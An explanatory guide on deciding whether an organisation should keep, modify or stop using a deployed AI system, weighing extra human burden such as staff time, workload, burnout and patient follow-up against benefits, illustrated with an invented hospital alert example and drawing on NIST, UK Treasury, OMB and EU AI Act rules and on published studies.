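# Deciding whether to keep an AI system in use: weighing extra human burden against benefit, with and without a common unit

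## The decision and the options it compares

An organisation that runs an AI system has to decide from time to time whether to keep it as it is, change it (or change how people use it), or stop using it. This continuation decision comes up when a contract runs out, staff complain or something goes wrong, and a careful organisation also schedules it in advance. The organisation weighs the system's benefits, such as earlier diagnoses or faster processing of applications, against the burden on people, who have to check its output, answer its alarms and repair its mistakes, and are sometimes harmed by a mistake that nobody caught.

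Burden and benefit are easy to weigh when both are measured in the same unit. If a system saves clerks 900 hours a year but takes them 200 hours to check, the net gain is 700 hours, and the only open question is whether another option would save more. Most cases lack a common unit. A hospital's system may help doctors treat more patients in time but interrupt nurses' shifts, and there is no standard rate for converting one into the other. Methods exist for both situations, but an organisation that uses a method designed for a common unit when there isn't one can get a precise answer that is wrong.

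### How continuing differs from adopting

*AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes adoption as an "initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy a system. Before adoption, an organisation has to rely on the vendor's tests and on trials in other places, whose results do not always hold in ordinary use. For example, randomised trials of computer-aided detection in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths during a bowel examination, led doctors to expect higher detection rates. The introduction to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, recounts how more recent studies of everyday practice have put that effect in question. When an organisation decides whether to keep a system,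 it also has its own record of use. After a year, a hospital can count its alerts, see how many were right and time what staff did about them. NIST accordingly asks organisations to define the business value of a new system and to re-evaluate that of an existing one.

The record, however, shows how people perform with the system and rather little about how they would perform without it, since the system has been running the whole time. It also goes out of date, because performance can shift once a system is in operation. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the framework's companion Playbook, gives this shift, called drift, as a reason for regular monitoring.

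Staff have also learned which alerts to take seriously, managers have rearranged shifts, and parts of the old routine may have gone. One worry is deskilling, the loss of an ability that people no longer practise. Direct evidence is thin. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced computer-aided detection, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and an association remained after statistical adjustment.

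This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so season, trend or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. Venet Osmani, professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that extra workload may also have played a part, since the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Another hospital therefore cannot use the study to estimate how much skill its own staff have lost. But the study does give that hospital a reason to stop assuming that staff would perform without the system as they did before it was introduced. An estimate of the effect of stopping has to be based on the staff's current skills.

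Money already spent drops out of the comparison. The UK Treasury, in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, defines sunk costs as costs that an organisation has already incurred and cannot change, and tells practitioners to exclude them. The reason is arithmetic. Write $S$ for past spending, and $b$ and $c$ for the future benefits and costs of each option. Then

$$(b_{\text{keep}} - c_{\text{keep}} - S) - (b_{\text{stop}} - c_{\text{stop}} - S) = (b_{\text{keep}} - c_{\text{keep}}) - (b_{\text{stop}} - c_{\text{stop}})$$

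and $S$ cancels, whatever its size. A system that cost ten million and a system that came free call for the same decision if their futures look the same. Nor does the point depend on having everything in one unit: past spending is identical under every option, so it cannot favour any of them.

In *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), which covers decisions to "initiate, renew, or expand" government programmes, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells analysts to ignore realised benefits as well as sunk costs. An analyst deciding whether to keep an AI system would therefore leave out both last year's licence fee and the benefit to patients the system helped last year. OMB allows analysts to use past experience only to help estimate future benefits and costs.

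The rule about sunk costs is easy to apply too widely. Next year's licence fee, a cancellation charge and the cost of retraining nurses to work without the system are not sunk. *The Green Book 2026* states explicitly that a resource the organisation has already paid for still has an opportunity cost if the organisation could sell it or put it to another use. For example, a server that runs the alerts could run something else. The opposite mistake, keeping a system in use because of what it has already cost, is common enough that exit conditions have to guard against it.

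### The closest official statement

The Manage function, one of four groups of tasks in the NIST framework, comes closest to an official statement of the continuation decision. Under Manage 1.1, organisations determine whether the system achieves its purposes and objectives "and whether its development or deployment should proceed". This covers both a developer that has not yet released a system and a hospital that has used one for three years. Other items apply more directly to the hospital. Under Manage 2.1, organisations take account of the resources they need to manage the risks, "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". Under Manage 2.4, they assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes do not fit its intended use.

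In the Playbook, NIST describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice and recommends tracking both after deployment. It also suggests that organisations document how they used evaluations to decide whether to scale up, continue or decommission a system, which is nearly the choice considered here. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to weigh risks against benefits, based on its own tolerance for risk.

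Most of the Playbook's examples of when to deactivate a system also concern danger: risks above the organisation's tolerance, fixes that are beyond its capacity or fall short of legal and other standards, and an impending risk that nobody can deal with in time. The only other example is a system at the end of its lifetime. A system could fit none of these examples and still burden people more than its benefits justify. People applying Manage 1.1 would catch such a case if they counted human effort when judging whether deployment should proceed. NIST gives some support for this in Map 3.2, which includes non-monetary costs among the things to examine and document.

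NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), so the wording of these items may change. The changes named in the notice on the framework are to references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and don't affect these items.

### A hospital alert system

Every later step uses the following example, which is invented, including its numbers. A hospital runs an AI system that estimates from patients' data who is deteriorating and alerts staff. The hospital is considering three options: keep the system as it is (A), keep it with a higher cutoff so that it produces fewer alerts (B), or stop it and go back to having nurses score each patient's condition and call for help when the score is bad enough (C). All figures are for 10,000 admissions a year.

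| | A: keep as is | B: keep, higher alert cutoff | C: stop, nurses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients recognised early | 380 | 350 | 300 |
| False alarms | 3,100 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Staff hours | 580 | 258 | 167 |
| Workload score (of 100, higher is heavier) | 62 | 51 | 48 |
| Detection gap between patient groups (points) | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Every alert, true or false, takes 10 minutes of staff time. Option A produces 380 + 3,100 = 3,480 alerts, which take 34,800 minutes, or 580 hours. The same calculation gives the other two figures for hours. The detection gap is the difference between patient groups in how often staff recognise deterioration early, so a smaller number is better. "Recognised early" means that staff noticed in time to act, not that the patient would otherwise have died, so anyone who reads the first row as lives saved will overrate Option A.

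Option A finds the most patients and has the smallest gap, while Option C is the easiest on staff by every measure in the table. With only those two options, the hospital would be choosing between 80 more patients recognised early and 413 fewer hours of work. Option B keeps 50 of those 80 early recognitions and uses about 92 of the 413 hours. It may not be the right choice, but a review limited to keeping or stopping the system would have left it out. *The Green Book 2026* recommends a shortlist of around five options so that decision makers have genuine choices, and a real hospital would probably want a few more than three. For example, it might send alerts to a specialist team or run the system only on the wards with the sickest patients.

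The table gives absolute figures for each option instead of differences from a column set to zero. This, too, follows the Treasury's advice, and it matters more for continuation than for adoption because the baseline is now different. When the hospital first considered the system, business as usual meant nurses scoring patients, and now it means the AI system. Under *The Green Book 2026*, business as usual has costs, benefits and risks of its own, though people tend to see whatever is in place as neutral. An appraiser who overstates those costs and risks makes change look better than it is, and one who understates them makes it look worse.

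### Terms for the comparison

The fallback is what people would do if the organisation stopped using the system. It is rarely to do nothing. In the example, nurses would do the scoring, which would take 167 hours a year. Counting all 580 hours of Option A as the AI system's burden would overstate that burden by 167 hours, because staff would spend those hours even without the system.

Incremental burden is the time, effort, strain and harm that people bear under one option beyond what they would bear under the alternative. The amount depends on which alternative is used, so a claim about how burdensome the system is remains incomplete without a named alternative. Compared with the fallback, Option A's incremental burden is 2,400 false alarms, 413 hours and 14 points of workload. Compared with Option B, it is 1,900 false alarms, about 322 hours and 11 points.

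A common unit is one measure, such as money, hours or patients helped, in which an organisation can express both burden and benefit. Using one requires an exchange rate, which is how much burden the organisation accepts for one unit of benefit, for instance how many hours of staff time for one more patient recognised early. Hours convert readily to money through wages, but other effects are harder to convert. *The Green Book 2026* distinguishes effects that have a monetary value, effects that analysts can put into numbers but not into money, and effects that only words can describe. The workload score belongs to the second group because it is a number with no obvious price. Still, a hospital that chooses A over B has in effect accepted 1,900 more false alarms in exchange for 30 more patients recognised early and a gap one point smaller, whether or not anyone wrote down a rate.

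Under a compensatory rule, a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. Adding everything up in money is such a rule, because enough extra patients will offset any number of extra hours. A non-compensatory constraint is a limit whose breach no amount of benefit can make up for. If the hospital sets a ceiling on the detection gap, it rejects any option above that ceiling, however many patients the option finds. One decision can use both, applying the limits first and then making trade-offs among the remaining options. A good deal of disagreement about keeping a system probably comes from this distinction. Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still want different options because one weighs unequal detection against other drawbacks and the other sets a limit on it that no option may exceed.

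### The order of steps

1. Name the options. Include at least one changed version of the system, and the fallback as it would work with today's staff.
2. Measure what each option delivers and what it demands of people, with the same definitions for all of them.
3. Apply the limits, and set aside any option that breaches one.
4. Try to express the remaining benefits and burdens in a common unit, at a stated exchange rate.
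5. Test whether the resulting number is enough to decide on. It is not if the ranking flips under another defensible rate, or if something important never made it into the sum.
6. Where the number does not suffice, work out how much benefit would justify the burden, and compare the options on several criteria without adding them up.
7. Allow for uncertainty in the measurements and in the forecast of what would happen after stopping.
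8. Fix exit conditions, that is, results agreed in advance that trigger a pause, a restriction or the end of use.

Limits come before benefits because people start to treat a limit as negotiable once they have seen how much they would gain by ignoring it. The Treasury's procedure in *The Green Book 2026* follows the same order. Constraints such as legal requirements and ethical standards can remove an option before anyone estimates its costs and benefits in detail, but business as usual stays in the comparison as a benchmark even when it fails to meet them. If Option A breached a limit, the hospital would therefore keep its column in the table but could not choose it.

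The common unit comes first because, where it works, the more elaborate comparisons are unnecessary. In their guides, both governments prefer a full cost-benefit analysis in money. For benefits that are hard to value in money, they provide a narrower method, cost-effectiveness analysis, which is usually used to find the cheapest way to get a given result. That method does not settle the hospital's case, because the options differ in both cost and the number of patients found.

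The list gives a default order, but the hospital may have to repeat steps. Uncertainty is seventh on the list but is present from the first measurement, and if the margin of error in step 2 is wide enough, the hospital may have to collect more data before it tries anything else. If a limit rules out every option, the hospital has to return to step 1. If an exit condition is met in March, the hospital starts the whole sequence again, with a longer record than it had the first time.

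## Measuring the extra burden on people

A hospital that measures burden only in staff hours will miss much of it. An alert takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, but it also interrupts whatever the nurse was doing, adds to the strain of the shift, and may lead to a blood test that the patient turns out not to need. Each of these burdens needs its own measure, and they don't all fall on the same people.

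| Burden | Who bears it in the hospital | How to measure it | Where it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Nurses and doctors who answer alerts | Software logs, observers | To whoever checks or corrects the output |
| Mental workload | The same staff, during the task | NASA Task Load Index | From doing a task to supervising it |
| Exhaustion | Staff, over weeks and months | Burnout questionnaires | To colleagues who cover for absent staff |
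| Interruptions | Whoever receives the alerts, and the patients they leave | Alerts per person per shift | To another ward, shift or team |
| Follow-up | Patients, and the staff who test them | Tests and examinations after each alert | To another department, or to patients' own time |

The last column is there because AI systems often move work without removing it. A doctor who no longer types notes has to check the notes the software drafts. For each saving, the hospital should record whether the work has gone or someone else now does it. It should also keep separate figures for different groups, because some people object to any offsetting of one person's burden against another's gain.

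### Time

Software usually records when people open a file, answer an alert or finish a note, and these logs measure time more reliably than memory does. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports both survey answers and logs from a three-month pilot. In it, 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Before the pilot, 25 of them reported spending eight hours a week or more on records outside clinic hours. Afterwards only 6 did, and most users reported saving hours a week. In the logs, time spent on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day. After-hours time, which the survey had asked about, fell by 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant.

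The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Harvey and colleagues analysed the logs only for the 45 clinicians who used the scribe on at least 60% of their notes. But heavy users should save more time than light users, so logs for all 79 would probably have widened the gap between the two sets. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a study that compared pilot participants with clinicians outside the pilot, shows a similar pattern, with a median saving of 2.4 minutes of record time per appointment and no reduction in after-hours use.

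People may also answer a different question from the one the organisation cares about. In May, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand and isn't very important. If the time needed to build that dashboard by hand were counted as time saved, the total would include hours that nobody would have spent.

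Logs are also incomplete because they record time at a screen but not the walk to the bedside. An observer with a stopwatch can fill some of these gaps. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used observers to time 169 consultations by nine clinicians, including 78 consultations with an AI scribe. Observation is expensive, but the hospital needs only enough to check its figure of ten minutes per alert. Option A produces 2,480 more alerts a year than Option C, so each minute of error in that figure changes the increment by about 41 hours a year. If an alert takes 12 minutes, the increment is 496 hours instead of 413.

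Large totals should be divided by the number of people they cover. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites nearly 16,000 hours of documentation saved across more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, or a little over two hours each. Ekstrom gives the period as ten weeks, which would mean about 14 minutes a week per physician. Harvey and colleagues give a similar total for a whole year, which would mean less than three minutes a week.

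Staff may fill the time they save with more work. Ekstrom also describes a study of five US academic health systems in which record-keeping time fell modestly and weekly visits rose slightly. If clinicians used the saved time to see more patients, the organisation has gained visits and should not count the same hours again as relief for staff.

### Workload and exhaustion

The most common measure of mental workload in studies of clinical AI is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, how well they performed, and frustration. On the performance scale, a higher rating means worse performance, so a higher number always means a heavier load. The simplest score is the average of the six ratings, from 0 to 100. The original version weights each rating by how much that scale contributed to the load.

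Many researchers shorten the six-scale questionnaire. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, kept only the questions about how mentally demanding writing notes is, how rushed it is, and how hard the person has to work. They dropped frustration and performance because these overlap with burnout, which they measured separately. An alert system may affect frustration more than any other scale, so the hospital would do better to keep all six.

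Published scores are also hard to compare with local ones, because some researchers report an average and others a total. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) lists one trial in which the score fell from 221 to 118, both above the maximum of a 100-point scale. The paper treats 10 points on the 100-point scale as the smallest difference that matters. By that standard, Option A (62) is noticeably heavier than Option B (51) and Option C (48), while the three-point difference between B and C is too small to matter much.

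Exhaustion builds up over weeks, and researchers try to measure it with burnout questionnaires. Olson and colleagues asked a single question with five possible answers and counted people as burned out if they chose the third answer, which begins "I am beginning to burn out", or a worse one. Among 186 clinicians, that share fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. On a ten-point version of the same scale, the average fell from 4.59 to 4.12. Both results come from the same answers, but the change in the percentage looks more impressive because many people scored close to the cutoff.

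Other reasons for caution about that result are that the clinicians were volunteers and there was no control group. Of the 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. The vendor sent the surveys at five of the six health systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the follow-up questions began "With Abridge", the name of the product. Harvey and colleagues studied the same product with the same kind of cutoff and found a fall from 59.5% to 50.6% that was not statistically significant. Their sample was small, and their test treated the two surveys as if different people had answered them, which makes a real change harder to detect.

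Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used validated questionnaires to measure workload or burnout among 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. In the 13 studies of AI note-taking, the burden generally fell. In a pooled analysis of three studies of burnout, the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86).

That interval describes the average effect. A hospital wants to know the effect in its own wards, so Gong and colleagues also give a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably lie. It runs from 0.06 to 3.82, which means burnout could nearly disappear, stay the same, or increase greatly. With only three studies pooled, the interval was almost certain to be wide. Most of the evidence also came from volunteers and early adopters in US outpatient clinics, usually over 8 to 12 weeks, which is probably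 too short to show whether people tire of checking, though long enough to detect relief at not having to type.

For AI that interprets images or supports decisions, the results were mixed or worse, and Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. The case closest to the invented hospital is a system that warned staff in a children's emergency department about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The workload score rose from 43 to 57 over six months, the same 14-point difference as between Option A and Option C. A tool for blood transfusion decisions did better, scoring 57.1 against 64.5 for the paper version, but 44 physicians and nurses tried it in a single simulated session. The favourable findings about note-taking are therefore a poor guide to the workload of an alert system.

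Hours and strain can also change independently. In one trial in the review, 238 physicians were randomly assigned to one of two AI scribes or their usual way of working. Perceived task load fell with both products, and it fell most with the one that did not significantly change documentation time. With software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but the workload score did not change significantly. An organisation that used only one of these measures would have missed either the relief from the scribe or the extra reading time with the prostate software.

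None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the effort of checking the AI's output. Nobody can yet tell from this literature how much AI note-taking reduces mental effort and how much it replaces the effort of writing with the effort of checking.

### Interruptions and follow-up

The alert log already contains most of the information the hospital needs about interruptions. Option A produces about 9.5 alerts a day, Option B about 4.2 and Option C about 2.7. Under Option A, 89% of alerts are false, compared with 70% under Option C. The 580 hours would be easier to bear as scheduled work than as 3,480 separate interruptions, but a yearly total doesn't distinguish between the two. An average would also hide any clustering of alerts on two wards or in the early morning, so the hospital should count alerts per nurse per shift and look at the worst shifts as well as the typical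 ones.

Follow-up burdens the people the system is used on, who have seldom chosen it. A patient may have to give blood or wake at three in the morning for an examination because of a false alarm. Option A produces 31 false alarms per 100 admissions and Option C produces 7, though some patients will have several and most will have none. In other settings, someone applying for a benefit might have to provide more documents, or a patient might need extra surveillance colonoscopies after software has found more small growths. The organisation can count the tests, visits and days of waiting that would not have happened without an alert, most of which will not appear in staff logs.

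Researchers often leave out the burden on patients too. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use. Most covered time and clinicians' satisfaction, but none used a validated instrument to assess communication with patients, and none compared results across languages and demographic groups. Ekstrom chose the six studies alone, as illustrations, and notes that the health systems may have measured such things without publishing them. Still, an omission in a note can cause trouble for the patient and the next doctor long after the visit. Asking patients can be as simple as using an existing survey, as Harvey and colleagues did with one that asks whether the clinician listened carefully. Among patients of the heavy users, 92.6% answered "Yes, definitely" before the pilot and 93.2% during it, a difference that could easily be chance.

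### Estimating the increment

All these measures give the burden under the option now in use. To find the extra burden, the organisation also has to estimate the burden under the alternative.

The simplest method is to compare the same people before and after a change, as nine of the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed did. But as with the Polish colonoscopy figures, the difference includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. People also often volunteer when their workload is at its worst, and some of them would have felt better a month later without any software. When the decision is whether to keep an existing system, the "before" measurements may be years old.

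A comparison group deals with part of this. If $Y$ is the burden per person, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = (Y^{\text{adopters}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{adopters}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{before}})$$

When people start using a system in different months, analysts can line each person up on their own starting date and compare them with colleagues who haven't started yet. Whatever affects both groups equally cancels out. This approach, known as staggered adoption, assumes that adopters would have followed the same trend as the others if they had not adopted.

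He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, applied this method to 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before they are added). By April 2026 the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so the researchers could not tell with this method whether AI had caused it. Their estimates of the average increase at adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical technique, and the lowest were not significant at the 5% level.

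Staggered adoption works less well if people choose when to use the system. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, attending physicians decided visit by visit whether to turn the scribe on. If they preferred it for straightforward patients, notes written with AI would take less time even if the software saved none. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* classifies each note from a network of emergency departments by whether AI helped to write it, so its results could be biased in the same way.

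Comparing users with non-users can give the wrong sign when the system also adds work for non-users. Suppose a system adds two hours a week to the work of people who use it, and three hours a week to the work of colleagues who don't use it but have to review what the users produce. Subtracting the non-users' increase from the users' increase gives 2 − 3 = −1, an apparent saving of one hour a week, although both groups are working longer. An organisation can avoid this by comparing whole teams or wards that don't share work.

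In a randomised trial, people are randomly assigned to use the system or not, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. If everyone will eventually get the system, a stepped-wedge trial can randomise the order in which they get it. One such trial in Gong and colleagues' review, of 66 clinicians over 24 weeks, found less exhaustion and disengagement with an AI scribe. A hospital that already runs its system could use the same design to test a change, for example by raising the alert cutoff ward by ward in random order. This would directly estimate the difference between Options A and B.

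In the best-known randomised trial, run in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source software developers list tasks they intended to do, then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. On average, the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points, which is another reason to prefer logs to recall. Randomisation doesn't account for people or tasks that never enter the trial.

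That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable and probably an understatement of the real speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection worse. Some of the same selection occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to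 attempt without AI.

Any organisation that has used a system for years should expect similar reluctance if it tries to test the fallback. Assigning whole wards for a fixed period makes it harder for individuals to opt out than assigning single tasks does.

### Burden that moves to reviewers

The developers whom He and colleagues followed took on little of the extra work themselves. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The load on reviewers grew more, roughly doubling per person, because the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times. This before-and-after figure comes from one company, and there was no comparison group because the change affected all reviewers at once.

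He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread from 19% to 84%. A manager who tracked only the average time spent reviewing each change could easily have mistaken this decline in human review for a gain in efficiency.

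It is less clear whether the code got worse. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But these measures would not detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years, and they may also miss ordinary defects.

Reviewers' own accounts are consistent with this. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% agreed that review now drained them more and 24% disagreed. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of those asked, 78% said that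 AI had improved the quality of their own reviewing, but people who used AI for review did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume. Only 9% of the people who received the survey answered it, and their comparisons with the past relied on memory, which can be unreliable.

Part of the burden is work that authors no longer do. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take over when a change arrives without a reason, proper testing or anyone responsible for it afterwards. Similarly, when an alert gives a nurse a risk score without an explanation, the nurse has to work out from the patient's record what might be wrong.

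The hospital's own logs may show signs of shallow checking. Suppose nurses spend ten minutes on each of Option A's alerts in January but only four by June. At that rate, the yearly total would fall from 580 hours to 232. The nurses may have learned to recognise false alarms, or they may have stopped going to the bedside. To find out, a senior clinician could re-examine a random sample of the alerts that nurses closed quickly, and the hospital could check whether staff still recognise as many deteriorating patients early. Until it has done both, the hospital should keep ten minutes per alert in its table and not credit Option A with saving 348 hours.

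## Limits a system must meet before its benefits count

An eligibility condition is a limit that an option must meet before anyone weighs its benefits, and no benefit can make up for failing it. Mistakes at this step are serious because people seldom go back to see what they gave up when they rejected an option early. The hospital therefore needs to be clear about which concerns deserve a limit and how those limits combine.

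### Meeting every limit, or settling one criterion first

Most screens use a conjunctive rule, under which an option passes only if it meets every limit. If $x_j$ is an option's result on criterion $j$ and $L_j$ is the ceiling for that criterion, the option is eligible when

$$x_j \le L_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

When the limit is a minimum, the inequality is reversed. Meeting one limit by a wide margin gives an option no advantage and doesn't make up for breaching another.

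Lexical priority is more demanding. People rank the criteria, pick the option that does best on the first, and use the second only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. A hospital that put the detection gap first would choose Option A, with a gap of 4 points, over Option B, with 5, and ignore the 1,900 extra false alarms. If it put workload first, it would choose Option C (48) over Option B (51), although three points is too small a difference to matter much by Gong and colleagues' ten-point standard.

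If the hospital fixes this by treating workload scores less than ten points apart as tied, it may be left with no best option. Suppose three other options have workload scores of 40, 48 and 56 and find 300, 330 and 360 patients. The second beats the first because their workloads count as tied and it finds more patients. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because its workload is 16 points lower, so each option loses to another.

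A conjunctive rule can't produce such a circle, because it compares each option with fixed limits, not with other options. (A veto in pairwise comparison, by contrast, stops an option from outranking another but does not remove it from the list.) But under a conjunctive rule, a tiny difference in score can decide whether an option is eligible. With a workload ceiling of 60, an option that scores 59.9 is eligible and one that scores 60.1 is not, though no nurse could feel the difference.

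### What earns a hard limit

Before setting a limit, the hospital's managers can imagine an option that breaches it slightly but brings an enormous benefit. If they would want to take that option, the criterion is a strong preference rather than a limit, and they should give it a heavy weight in the later comparison. Four kinds of concern can still justify a limit after this test.

Legal prohibition is the simplest limit, since an organisation has no authority to trade it away. Rights are similar, even where the law is unclear. If staff are less likely to notice a patient's deterioration because of the group the patient belongs to, better care for other people doesn't answer that patient's complaint. Severe and irreversible harm also requires a limit, because nobody can compensate a patient who has died, and the organisation can't correct its decision afterwards. The last limit applies to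 burdens that people have not agreed to bear. Nurses accept some strain when they take the job and can bargain over more, but patients woken for an examination because of a false alarm have had no chance to agree or bargain.

Most other things should stay trade-offs, including spending, staff hours within contracted time, and inconvenience that ends when the system is no longer used. The managers may care a great deal about them, but a small increase in one is usually worth accepting for a large enough benefit elsewhere.

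Keeping the list short also makes measurement error less likely to rule out a sound option. Suppose an option truly meets eight limits, and each measurement has a 95% chance of confirming that it does. If the errors are independent, the option has a $0.95^8$, or about 66%, chance of passing all eight, so the hospital would reject it about one time in three.

### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

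The most developed government limits of this kind now in force for AI bind US federal agencies. OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, give affected people access to human review and appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. If a use fails to comply with any one of these practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

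Patient risk assessment is on the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so an alert system in a federal veterans' hospital would probably be covered. But all seven practices concern procedure, and none sets a maximum number of false alarms or a maximum workload. A hospital could follow every one of them and still use a system that exhausts its nurses, so it would have to set its own limits on burden.

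An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. Agencies also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as law and policy allow.

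The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results at 28 agencies that the news site contacted. Some agencies stopped using systems. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported on 90 deployed high-impact uses, moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Hardly any agency used a waiver.

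These reclassifications may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But they show that how a limit's scope is defined can matter more than the limit itself. Hiring is a harder case because Vought lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses. Yet the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is likely to fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

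Exceptions can weaken a limit even more directly. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that under a directive in effect since September, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". His complaint is mostly that the directive does not require independent review of waivers, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, though Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts this will restrain a determined officer. The National Archives allows its officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National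 Law Review.

### Residual risk and suspension under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the Act's rule on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. The Article does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who judges it, so in practice much depends on the thresholds the provider picks.

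The hospital would be a deployer, and its duty is closer to a condition for stopping use. If a deployer has reason to think that a system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk as the Act defines it, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and to suspend use. Nothing in the Article allows a deployer to continue because the benefits are large.

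Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of high-risk areas, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as part of products under EU safety law. For systems already in use on those dates, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An organisation could therefore keep an old system exempt by leaving its design alone, but avoiding the duties is a poor reason not to improve a system.

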